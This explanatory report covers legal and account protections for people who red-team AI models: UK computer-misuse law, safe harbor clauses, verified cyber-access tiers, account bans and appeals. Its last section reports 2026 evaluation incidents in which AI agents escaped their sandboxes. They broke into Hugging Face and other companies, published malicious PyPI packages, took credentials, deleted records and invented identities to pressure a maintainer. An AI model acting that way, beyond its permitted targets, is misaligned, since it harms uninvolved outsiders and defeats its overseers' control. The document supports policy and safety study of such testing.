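British researchers face a broader criminal law. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The access doesn't have to succeed, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. Mondaq's *Computer Misuse And Hacking Offences* explains that either the defendant or the computer must be in the UK, so a tester in London could fall under the act even if the model runs in Virginia.

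Sending a prompt certainly causes a computer to perform a function, so the argument would be about authorization. A paying user may run the model, but the developer's terms forbid certain requests, and the tester knows this. According to Mondaq, the UK's highest court has suggested that someone entitled to use a police database can still be guilty if they look at a type of information they are not allowed to see. A prosecutor could try to extend this reasoning to a type of answer that the developer has blocked. It is far from certain that this would succeed, because the police records already existed and the model's answer did not, but British testers lack the clearer protection that *Van Buren* gives American testers.

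Campaigners have sought a statutory defense, a protection written into the act, for years. Security Minister Dan Jarvis announced on December 3, 2025 that the government was looking at creating one. An opposition proposal in February 2026 would have required the government to review the need for a defense within 12 months of a new cybersecurity bill becoming law, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* reports that members of Parliament withdrew the proposed changes after ministers assured them that reform was coming. The government then announced a reform in the King's Speech in May, as part of a National Security Bill.

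The plans are much narrower than campaigners had hoped. People briefed on them told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that the defense would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people (0.4% of the workforce) hold. The Home Office said in May that it was still refining the proposal.

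These terms would give even those 300 people almost no legal protection for jailbreak testing. Prompting a model is not scanning, and a tester who has to stop at the first success cannot measure how often a jailbreak works. The plans also require accredited people to carry out tests personally, and don't address tests run by AI systems. Computer Weekly quotes a supporter of reform who wants a public-interest defense so that defenders can use AI tools with legal certainty.

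### What a safe harbor promises, clause by clause

A company cannot change these laws, but it can give researchers permission in advance, which matters because liability under both the CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act depends on whether access was authorized. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues drafted a template for such a promise, with a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against account penalties. HackerOne (2026) announced its own version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on January 20. The text, in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, is short enough to compare clause by clause.

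Both versions protect people based on their conduct, so a student or hobbyist can qualify without a title or an invitation. OpenAI, by contrast, selects its network of outside testers through applications and may commission them for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

HackerOne's promise covers AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and research "reported to us while this program is active". Read literally, that wording could leave researchers unprotected if the company closes its program during a test, or if they try 200 prompts without success and so may have nothing to report. Anyone relying on the promise would be wise to report failed attempts too.

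HackerOne's definition of acceptable conduct follows the Justice Department's, with some useful changes. It covers "using" an AI system as well as accessing it, and extends from security flaws to any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which clearly includes jailbreaks. It also drops the word "solely", so a researcher who tests a model partly for a paid job or a paper is more likely to be covered, although the findings must still serve mainly to improve safety or security. Researchers may be disqualified if they withhold findings until someone pays, cause needless damage, take sensitive data, or copy a model to build a competitor. Longpre and colleagues add a duty to report promptly and to keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

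Both versions waive the terms of use for the research to a limited extent. Without this waiver, a company could promise not to sue under computer-crime laws and still treat every test as a breach of contract.

The wording of the promise not to take legal action varies in small ways that could matter. Longpre and colleagues name the CFAA and the DMCA, and rule out legal threats as well as lawsuits, which is valuable because a lawyer's letter may be enough to silence a student. HackerOne's text doesn't mention threats or name either law, but it covers "bypassing technological measures" and includes a promise not to report the researcher. For ordinary software, GitHub also protects researchers who accidentally break its rules.

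If a third party sues the researcher, a company that has adopted either text will say that the researcher acted in good faith. Under HackerOne's version, the company does this only if the researcher asks and the company has the information. The statement could help the researcher in court, but neither text requires the company to pay for a lawyer.

HackerOne's statement has no clause on researchers keeping their accounts. It offers protection from "adversarial legal action", and closing an account is not legal action, though a researcher might argue that the exemption from the terms of use removes the grounds for a ban. An automated system could also suspend the account before anyone has read the report. Longpre and colleagues wrote their technical safe harbor for this problem. Under it, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith researchers, review research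 proposals independently, offer an appeal, and restore accounts it had wrongly restricted.

The companies that adopt these texts would still want to decide who acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider who decides to be the most important condition of a legal safe harbor, and they object that Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over the question in 2024. Researchers get little security from a promise that the company can cancel by its own judgment. HackerOne's statement doesn't reserve this discretion for the company, but it doesn't provide for an independent judge either, and researchers who are unsure are expected to ask the company first.

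The 2025 proposal by 34 authors, which Longpre and Appel summarized, asks developers to run disclosure programs with a wide scope and a legal safe harbor. It also calls for standard report forms, rules for researchers, and shared channels to pass reports between affected companies. The shared channels would help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, a problem neither safe harbor text addresses. HackerOne's text would be easier to adopt because a company can publish it without waiting for anyone else.

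### How many AI companies offer protection

Most AI companies are not yet debating specific clauses. The fullest evidence comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a later version of the vendor survey that found no disclosure channel at 36% of companies. Piao, Li and Woods took product lists in nine AI categories from the market research firm Gartner and removed duplicates, which left 264 companies. They then looked for each company's policy in standard security files on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

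They found 168 companies with some policy or security contact, and 48 whose documents mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Two researchers separately classified a sample of 100 passages from those 48 companies' documents and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. One of them then classified the remaining passages.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies (17%), typically those that build models, state which AI flaws they accept and which they don't. The 115 "silent" companies (44%), typically makers of generative AI apps, have a policy that doesn't mention AI flaws. The 103 "restrictive" companies (39%) either reject AI reports or have no channel for receiving them. Since 96 companies had no channel, only about seven restrictive companies seem to have one and turn AI reports away.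 Far more companies have no channel or have a policy that doesn't mention AI flaws.

These groups do not directly show how many researchers have legal protection. A proactive company may state that jailbreaks are out of scope, which removes the uncertainty but leaves the researcher without legal protection. With a silent company, the researcher has to guess whether a safe harbor for "security vulnerabilities" covers a jailbreak.

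The largest developers have expanded their protections slightly. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, a standard that suits software bugs better than jailbreaks.

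No major AI developer appears to have announced adopting HackerOne's framework. Neither CyberScoop's report on the launch nor Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* named an adopter. HackerOne's customers can adopt the framework and display a banner on their profile, so a researcher can check a particular company before testing. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* argues that companies need to make a clear statement because the law is uncertain, but such statements are still largely missing for the strongest models.

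### Whether attackers could claim protection

The main objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would use it too. An attacker caught extracting exploit code could claim to be a researcher, and the attacker's prompts might look the same as a real researcher's. The Record reports that the British government has a similar worry about a broad defense in the Computer Misuse Act.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on following the rules, and that someone can check this afterward. A person who sold the method, used the output against a victim or never reported the flaw would not qualify. Portugal has written similar conditions into law. As Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) explains, researchers there must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, avoid harmful methods such as installing malware, and delete any data within 10 days of the fix. A court can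 check most of these conditions without guessing what the researcher was thinking. British industry also told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. This claim comes from people who want the reform, but the government could test it.

This reply is convincing for lawsuits. A criminal who plans to attack a hospital is unlikely to be deterred by the threat of a civil claim from an AI developer, so the developer gives up little by promising not to sue people who follow the rules. The developer of a hosted model may also have better evidence than a software vendor. Prompts and answers pass through its servers, so it can compare what a person did with what they reported.

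The argument is less convincing for account bans. A lawsuit can wait until the facts are clear, but an attacker whose account stays open during a review can keep using it to produce exploit code. AISI's testers needed only hours to get malicious answers from Fable 5, and an attacker might work as fast. An attacker could also report one jailbreak to appear to be acting in good faith while keeping a better one.

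Longpre and colleagues accept that companies may need to check some researchers in advance. They suggest that universities, non-profits or the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which shares computing resources with researchers, could do this on the companies' behalf. Each organization would have its own access keys, approve its own researchers and take responsibility for misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan in a similar role for research on its social media data.

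This brings back part of the problem that conduct rules were meant to solve, because people without ties to an approved organization could be excluded. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, made the same criticism of the government's accreditation plan, saying it would "criminalise the individual, not the act". A reasonable compromise would offer the legal promise to everyone who follows the rules and require advance checks only for accounts that need to stay open while they produce dangerous output.

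### What no developer can promise

A developer cannot grant immunity from prosecution. If it said that a test was authorized, a charge of unauthorized access would be much harder to prove, but prosecutors decide whether to bring one. Some outputs are also illegal regardless of permission. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly generating certain material, particularly images and video, can be a crime in some countries even for testers. They recommend that governments issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbors for this work, which may require legislation.

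A developer also cannot authorize testing on behalf of other companies. HackerOne's statement explicitly does not bind third parties, which matters for AI because many companies sell products that run on another developer's model. Suppose a small company adopts the safe harbor for a customer service chatbot built on an OpenAI model. It can permit tests of its own product, but it cannot waive OpenAI's terms for the underlying model. The researcher's prompts may reach OpenAI's servers, where they could trigger action against the small company's account. A careful researcher would therefore need permission from both companies.

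The same limit applies if a jailbroken model finds a flaw in someone else's software. The AI developer's promise covers the jailbreak, but it doesn't give the researcher the right to try the flaw on a bank's live system. Governments can also restrict a model regardless of what its developer has promised, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed.

Clearer guidance from prosecutors would reduce some of this uncertainty. HackerOne has pressed the Justice Department to explain how its 2022 policy applies to AI research. The department had not done so when the company launched its own framework in January 2026.

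## Account bans, blocked requests and verified access for security work

Even if a developer has promised not to sue a researcher, it can still ban their account or block their requests. These decisions depend largely on automated systems that process the requests but usually have little information about who sent them or why. For security professionals who are repeatedly blocked, developers now offer verified access, which lets them use more of a model's security capabilities after the developer checks who they are and why they need it.

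### From a request to a ban

In a post about Fable 5's return, Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring as safeguards alongside refusal training and classifiers. The model may refuse a request, or a classifier may block it or pass it to a weaker model. At first, Anthropic did not always tell users when this happened. Two days after Fable 5's launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company would start announcing when it rejected or downgraded a request. A tester who doesn't know about a switch may record the weaker model's answer as Fable's.

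A block stops one request and leaves the account open. If Anthropic concludes that a user has broken its rules, it may warn the user, suspend the account or close it. *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, an article in the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, compares the rules of three companies. Anthropic can close accounts for repeated policy violations or for signing up from a region it doesn't serve. OpenAI can close them for improper account sharing or failure to complete a required identity check. Google may restrict a Gemini user after repeated violations, and the restriction sometimes affects the whole Google account. Attempts to jailbreak a model can put an account at risk at all three companies.

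Anthropic doesn't state in its descriptions of its classifiers how many blocked requests lead to a ban, so a researcher who is blocked repeatedly can't tell whether their account could be banned.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, more than 16 times the 690,000 it banned in the first half of 2025. Growth in the number of users may explain part of the increase. The totals cover every kind of violation, and it is not possible to tell from them how many of the banned users were security researchers.

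### What Fable 5's classifiers block

Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories, according to how much they offer attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water system, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (an authorized attack on a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit the work to known users |
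| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that existing tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. Anthropic blocks some activities that it acknowledges defenders regularly carry out, such as practicing how to evade detection, because they can cause harm and are common in real attacks. It also places searches for vulnerabilities in one of two categories, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. Users often can't know this before they ask, and a classifier has to estimate it. The right category also changes over time, since several models may be able to find a flaw next year that only Fable can find today.

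Anthropic deals with this uncertainty through its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. The margin includes much low-risk work and some benign work. For example, a bank's programmer might ask Fable whether a login page contains a well-known type of flaw. Anthropic would like to allow this, but the classifier may block it because an attacker could use almost the same words. A wider margin blocks more disguised attacks but also more legitimate requests.

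Anthropic lists malware analysis as benign for Fable 5. But the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* warns that classifiers on the company's generally available models may interrupt this work, and advises affected professionals to apply for verified access. A defender may therefore need to pass an identity check to do work that Anthropic considers harmless.

### Why most flagged users can be innocent

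A classifier that is right nearly all the time can still flag far more innocent people than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has one million accounts and attackers own 0.1% of them, or 1,000. Its classifier flags 95% of the attackers' accounts and 1% of the other 999,000. That gives 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about 91% of the flagged users are innocent.

Now suppose that a second review clears 90% of the innocent users and keeps the flag on 95% of the attackers.

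| Stage | Attackers | Innocent users | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Still flagged after the review | about 902 | 999 | 53% |

The review clears almost 9,000 innocent people, but also about 48 attackers. If the service then bans everyone who is still flagged, more than half of the banned users will have done nothing wrong. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the 10,940 flagged accounts would take about 1,800 hours, roughly one employee's working year.

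Reducing the classifier's false positives would help more. If it flagged 0.1% of innocent users instead of 1%, the same review would result in bans for about 100 innocent users and the 902 attackers, so only about 10% of the banned users would be innocent.

An average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged. Suppose 5,000 of the million accounts belong to security professionals, and the classifier flags half of them because their normal work looks like an attack. Security professionals would then hold 0.5% of the accounts but receive a quarter of the false flags. A developer could report a low error rate across all users even if its system was nearly unusable for the people most likely to find and report flaws.

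A false block is also much less harmful than a false ban, because a blocked user can reword the request or use another tool, while a banned user may lose stored work and credit along with the account. A developer can therefore reasonably block requests on weak evidence, as Anthropic does with its safety margin, as long as it requires much stronger evidence for a ban.

### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

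Anthropic first ran two programs. Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to Anthropic's Mythos models from April 2026, starting with about 50 participants and adding 150 more in June. The original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In July, approved users still could not use them for prohibited purposes such as ransomware development, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. On October 6, Anthropic merged the two into one three-tier program. Existing members will move to the highest tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

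OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was focusing less on restricting what models do and more on verifying who uses them. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. The table compares the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December 2026 with OpenAI's as of late November.

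| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, with up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, with up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
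| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development, with access to specialized security models |

The companies differ most in how they treat their newest models. Every Anthropic tier includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the latest Mythos models, up to Mythos 5.2. An individual with Defense Access can use Anthropic's most capable family of security models, though only for defensive work. OpenAI gives Blue users fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but keeps its standard safeguards for them on its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and the newer GPT-6.2 models. Only Red users get fewer refusals on those models, and they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

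In Anthropic's own test, the access tier strongly affected how much Opus 5.5 could complete. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the model made five attempts at each of ten challenges at each access level, and that every challenge required a multistage cyber operation. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. The challenges resemble attacks, so Anthropic presumably meant Defense Access to stop most of them. The test did not measure how often the same safeguards interrupt ordinary defensive work, which most applicants would want to know.

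Anthropic asks individuals for a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing that it recently received credit for a CVE or holds a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and a redacted report, contract or client reference.

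Users accept more monitoring in return for fewer blocks. Anthropic keeps the data of everyone in its program to look for misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. It makes an exception for organizations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI doesn't include a retention exemption with Daybreak, but customers can arrange one separately. Retention matters to security researchers because records of their work may describe unfixed flaws.

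Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system until it stops working. Anthropic's members also need separate approval to offer a security service based on Claude, and OpenAI bars Daybreak users from passing their access on to customers.

### Permission to test the safeguards themselves

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states in its program description whether members may look for jailbreaks in the company's own models. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, and Anthropic's Red Team tier is also for authorized tests. Only the developer can authorize an attack on its own classifiers, so a bank's permission to test the bank's network wouldn't cover one. Members would be safer assuming that verified access doesn't include the developer's permission.

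OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which Daybreak users must accept, bans compromising the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of an information system. The CVE definition that excludes most jailbreaks uses the same three properties, so a researcher could argue that a jailbreak is not cyber abuse. However, OpenAI's other usage policies still apply, and the researcher might only get to make this argument after being banned.

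A verified account is also poorly suited to testing the safeguards on ordinary accounts. The developer has relaxed some of the classifiers on a verified account, so a harmful answer may be one that the account is allowed to receive. Testers need an ordinary account to see what an ordinary attacker would see, but nothing on that account identifies them as researchers. This testing requires an account with normal safeguards and protection from automatic bans, which neither program offers.

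In June, Anthropic named safety testers among the groups it wanted to add to Project Glasswing. But the tiers it announced in October are for people who protect or test other systems, and none of the tier descriptions mention people who test Claude. Researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the company's HackerOne program, but this does not by itself protect the accounts they used to produce them.

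### Independent and foreign researchers

Individuals can get only the lowest tier at either company, though OpenAI says a few may hold Daybreak Red as an exception. They can't apply for it as individuals. This limits bug bounty hunters, many of whom work alone. Those who do can use Defense Access to check whether a flaw is real, but Anthropic places exploit development in the Red Team tier. They may therefore be unable to use the model for the proof of concept that vendors expect in a good report.

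The companies favor organizations because an organization has a registration number, managers who can answer for its staff and a reputation that others can check. It can also meet security requirements, such as company-controlled devices and background checks, that make little sense for one person. But these facts are limited evidence of how people will behave. A well-documented firm may employ a careless tester, and an individual with years of credited CVEs may be more trustworthy than a new company with two certified employees. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit from a testing firm as evidence for Red Team Access, so it could accept the same evidence from an individual.

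Foreign applicants can qualify too. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly received access to Mythos in June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). But foreign applicants are in a less secure position than American ones. Anthropic considers an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government, giving that government influence over which foreign power companies and banks can use the least restricted version of Claude.

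These concerns are legitimate, since an honest researcher may live under a government that can demand the research. But applicants can't change their country's laws, and Anthropic's list of factors doesn't identify which countries or laws would lead to a refusal. Verified access also wouldn't have protected a foreign researcher from the June export controls.

### Complaints from researchers in 2026

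Verification has not ended the blocks. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes complaints from a July TechCrunch report that the same request may get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal on another, even for approved users. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that this affects defenders because it is hard to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, since the flaw may turn out to be unreachable in practice.

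Anthropic admits that approved users will still have some requests blocked by mistake. In an email the software company Fintable (2026) posted in September, Anthropic's safeguards team directs approved users to a form for reporting suspected false alarms and says staff will review the block. This is useful, but only for people already in the program.

Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told TechCrunch that these restrictions push law-abiding researchers toward Chinese models such as the GLM family, which they can run on their own machines without identity checks or monitoring. Matt Brown, a security consultant, used GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. When researchers switch to these models, the developers of hosted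 models lose the chance to see how skilled people use their systems and to learn from what they find.

Some people run models locally for reasons other than the blocks. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said his company prefers local models for finding and exploiting flaws because it doesn't want to send valuable secrets to an outside service. Better classifiers wouldn't remove that concern. Other researchers told TechCrunch that the restrictions barely affect them because they use AI for routine preparation and look for the flaws themselves.

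The best-known dispute over a ban concerns a security researcher who uses the name log4j. In October 2026, log4j posted on X about gaining full control of their own Samsung television and finding software that they said collected data for advertising. OpenAI disabled log4j's account about two days later, on October 23. *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), from the Vietnamese outlet CafeF, gives the most detail. According to log4j, OpenAI's email gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason and included an appeal button, but named no specific activity. Log4j said the ban cost them about $500.

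Log4j denies using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities and says they used them only for reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its finished code) on their own computer. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* reports that log4j used OpenAI tools to hack the television, which conflicts with that denial. Log4j's post about the ban did not mention the television, so the timing may be a coincidence. By October 28, OpenAI had not confirmed what led to the ban, according to Kiến Thức.

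Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that users should not lose their accounts merely for reverse engineering. He described the restrictions as largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing them. His comments support log4j's general complaint, but they don't show what log4j did or that OpenAI banned the account by mistake.

OpenAI's published rules would not have settled the matter for log4j in advance. Its Daybreak page lists reverse engineering as a type of authorized offensive testing but does not specify whether people with ordinary accounts may do it on devices they own. Another user asked OpenAI on October 24 to publish clear guidance on this point.

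### What a fair procedure would include

A fair procedure could have safeguard testers register before their first test. Both companies already check who their verified users are, but a tester would also need to submit a plan with the account name, the dates and the kind of behavior under test. A reviewer could then compare any suspicious request with the plan. Attackers might register too, so registration should not switch off any classifiers. It should only guarantee that a person reviews the case before the developer closes the account, unless there are signs of an attack on someone else.

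The developer should notify the user of any ban and give a reason. A label such as "Cyber Abuse" is too vague for an effective appeal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as modifying code, that can be innocent or abusive depending on their context. Often only the user can explain that context, and to do so they need to know which activity led to the ban.

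The usual argument against giving detailed reasons for bans and blocked requests is that they would teach attackers how to avoid detection. This is a serious concern for offline monitoring, where attackers don't know what gave them away. It is a much weaker concern for classifiers that block requests in real time, because attackers can already see which requests fail. Anthropic has also published a detailed list of what its Fable 5 classifiers are meant to block.

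A developer could name the rule, the date and the general type of activity without revealing how it detected the violation. It should be able to find the relevant requests, since OpenAI asks blocked Daybreak users to send the time and request number when they contact support. If naming the type of activity would reveal too much, the developer could instead give the full evidence to an independent reviewer.

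The next step is human review, and the reviewer needs to understand security work. Someone who sees only exploit code in a conversation may reasonably assume malicious intent, while an experienced tester would check whether the target was the user's own system. CafeF repeats one user's claim that OpenAI rejected an appeal in under an hour with a form letter, and another's that the company restored an account about 20 minutes after repeated appeals. Nobody has verified either claim, but if both are true, appealing repeatedly may matter as much as the evidence.

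Appeals also need a deadline. Anthropic aims to decide applications for Defense Access within two days, but Kiến Thức found no uniform time limit for appeals at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A slow appeal can delay a disclosure case. A researcher who opens a new account while waiting may break the rules and weaken the appeal.

Outsiders can learn little from the available figures about how well appeals work. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or about 3.3% of those appealed, according to company data collected by the campaign group No AI Lockout. Anthropic may rarely ban people by mistake, or its reviewers may miss most of the mistakes. Separate figures for cyber bans, including how many Anthropic reversed after a human review, would help outsiders tell which is true.

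Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw verified access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Longpre and colleagues objected to the same kind of wording in safe harbor promises. Because Anthropic has already identified its verified users, it could reasonably let them appeal to someone outside the team that made the decision. It could also let them download their conversations during the appeal, since these may be the only evidence of the jailbreak they were trying to report.

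## Rules for testing hacking capabilities without harming outsiders

A developer that protects researchers from bans and lawsuits can fairly ask them not to harm anyone else while they test. Longpre and Appel make safe harbor depend on whether a researcher followed the developer's rules of engagement. But between January and July 2026, AI models attacked companies and people who had no part in the tests the models were undergoing. The testers were OpenAI, AISI and a company that several developers hire, and all had more staff and money than an independent researcher. Their reports give the best evidence of which rules a safe test needs.

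### How a hacking test works

A hacking test gives a model a target, a task and some tools. The target may be a single machine or a simulated network, called a cyber range. In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a secret, called the flag, on another machine and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. A program called a harness runs the model's commands and returns the results, so the model can work for hours without human help. The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from everything else.

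Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that testers usually let a model choose its own method because they want to learn which routes it can find.

Testers also often switch off the safety classifiers. Otherwise a test may end at the first prompt, as it did for Opus 5.5 without verified access, without showing how skilled the model is. A developer needs to know what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. The tested model is therefore more dangerous than the public version, and the sandbox has to make up for the missing safeguards.

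### Why permission and a list of targets are not enough

An ordinary penetration test starts with written permission from the system's owner. The contract names the machines the testers may attack and the events that should make them stop, such as finding customer records. This works because human testers know that attacking any other machine may be a crime, and they can call the client if something looks wrong.

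An AI agent, a model that acts through tools, chooses its own next step, so the person who signed the contract may not know what it is attacking. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) points out that disclosure programs ask whether a tester was authorized to test a system, and that this question has no correct answer for an agent that had permission to test one system and improvised its way into another.

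Stop conditions are also less reliable, because the agent has to recognize that it has left the test. Test environments are deliberately realistic, so realistic details are weak evidence that a target is real. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it realized that its target was real, but when Anthropic later reran it from points in the record of that run, it usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

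The risk of harming an outsider grows with the number of test runs. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an outsider in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 63% over 1,000 runs and more than 99% over 5,000.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit software. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but agents could install software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted. The agents got around these limits, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private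 data. In an update to its first notice, OpenAI (2026) added that they also used accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to *Policy Pulse*, its staff analyzed the attack logs with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model on their own servers, because the commercial models they tried first refused to examine attack code. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

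OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access. On July 5, after agents' activity caused an outage, the security team opened an incident and later rebuilt the affected service. But the leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and testing resumed.

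The second group of cases involves Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that runs security tests for AI developers. Its test environments were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left some of them connected. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into outside systems, affecting three organizations:

- Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic's later assessment adds that it deleted records.
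- Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious as these four.

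Models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its model exploited a real website because the site's domain matched the fictional target's name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that some models took offensive action in the real world after internet access was "unintentionally made available". But Irregular did not say how many incidents there were, The Record reported, so the public has learned about them mainly from its customers. Meta, like the other two developers, blamed a misconfigured test environment.

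UK AISI's case was different because it had allowed internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models and describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

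By these figures, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 went out of bounds. This is not a reliable comparison of the two models because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

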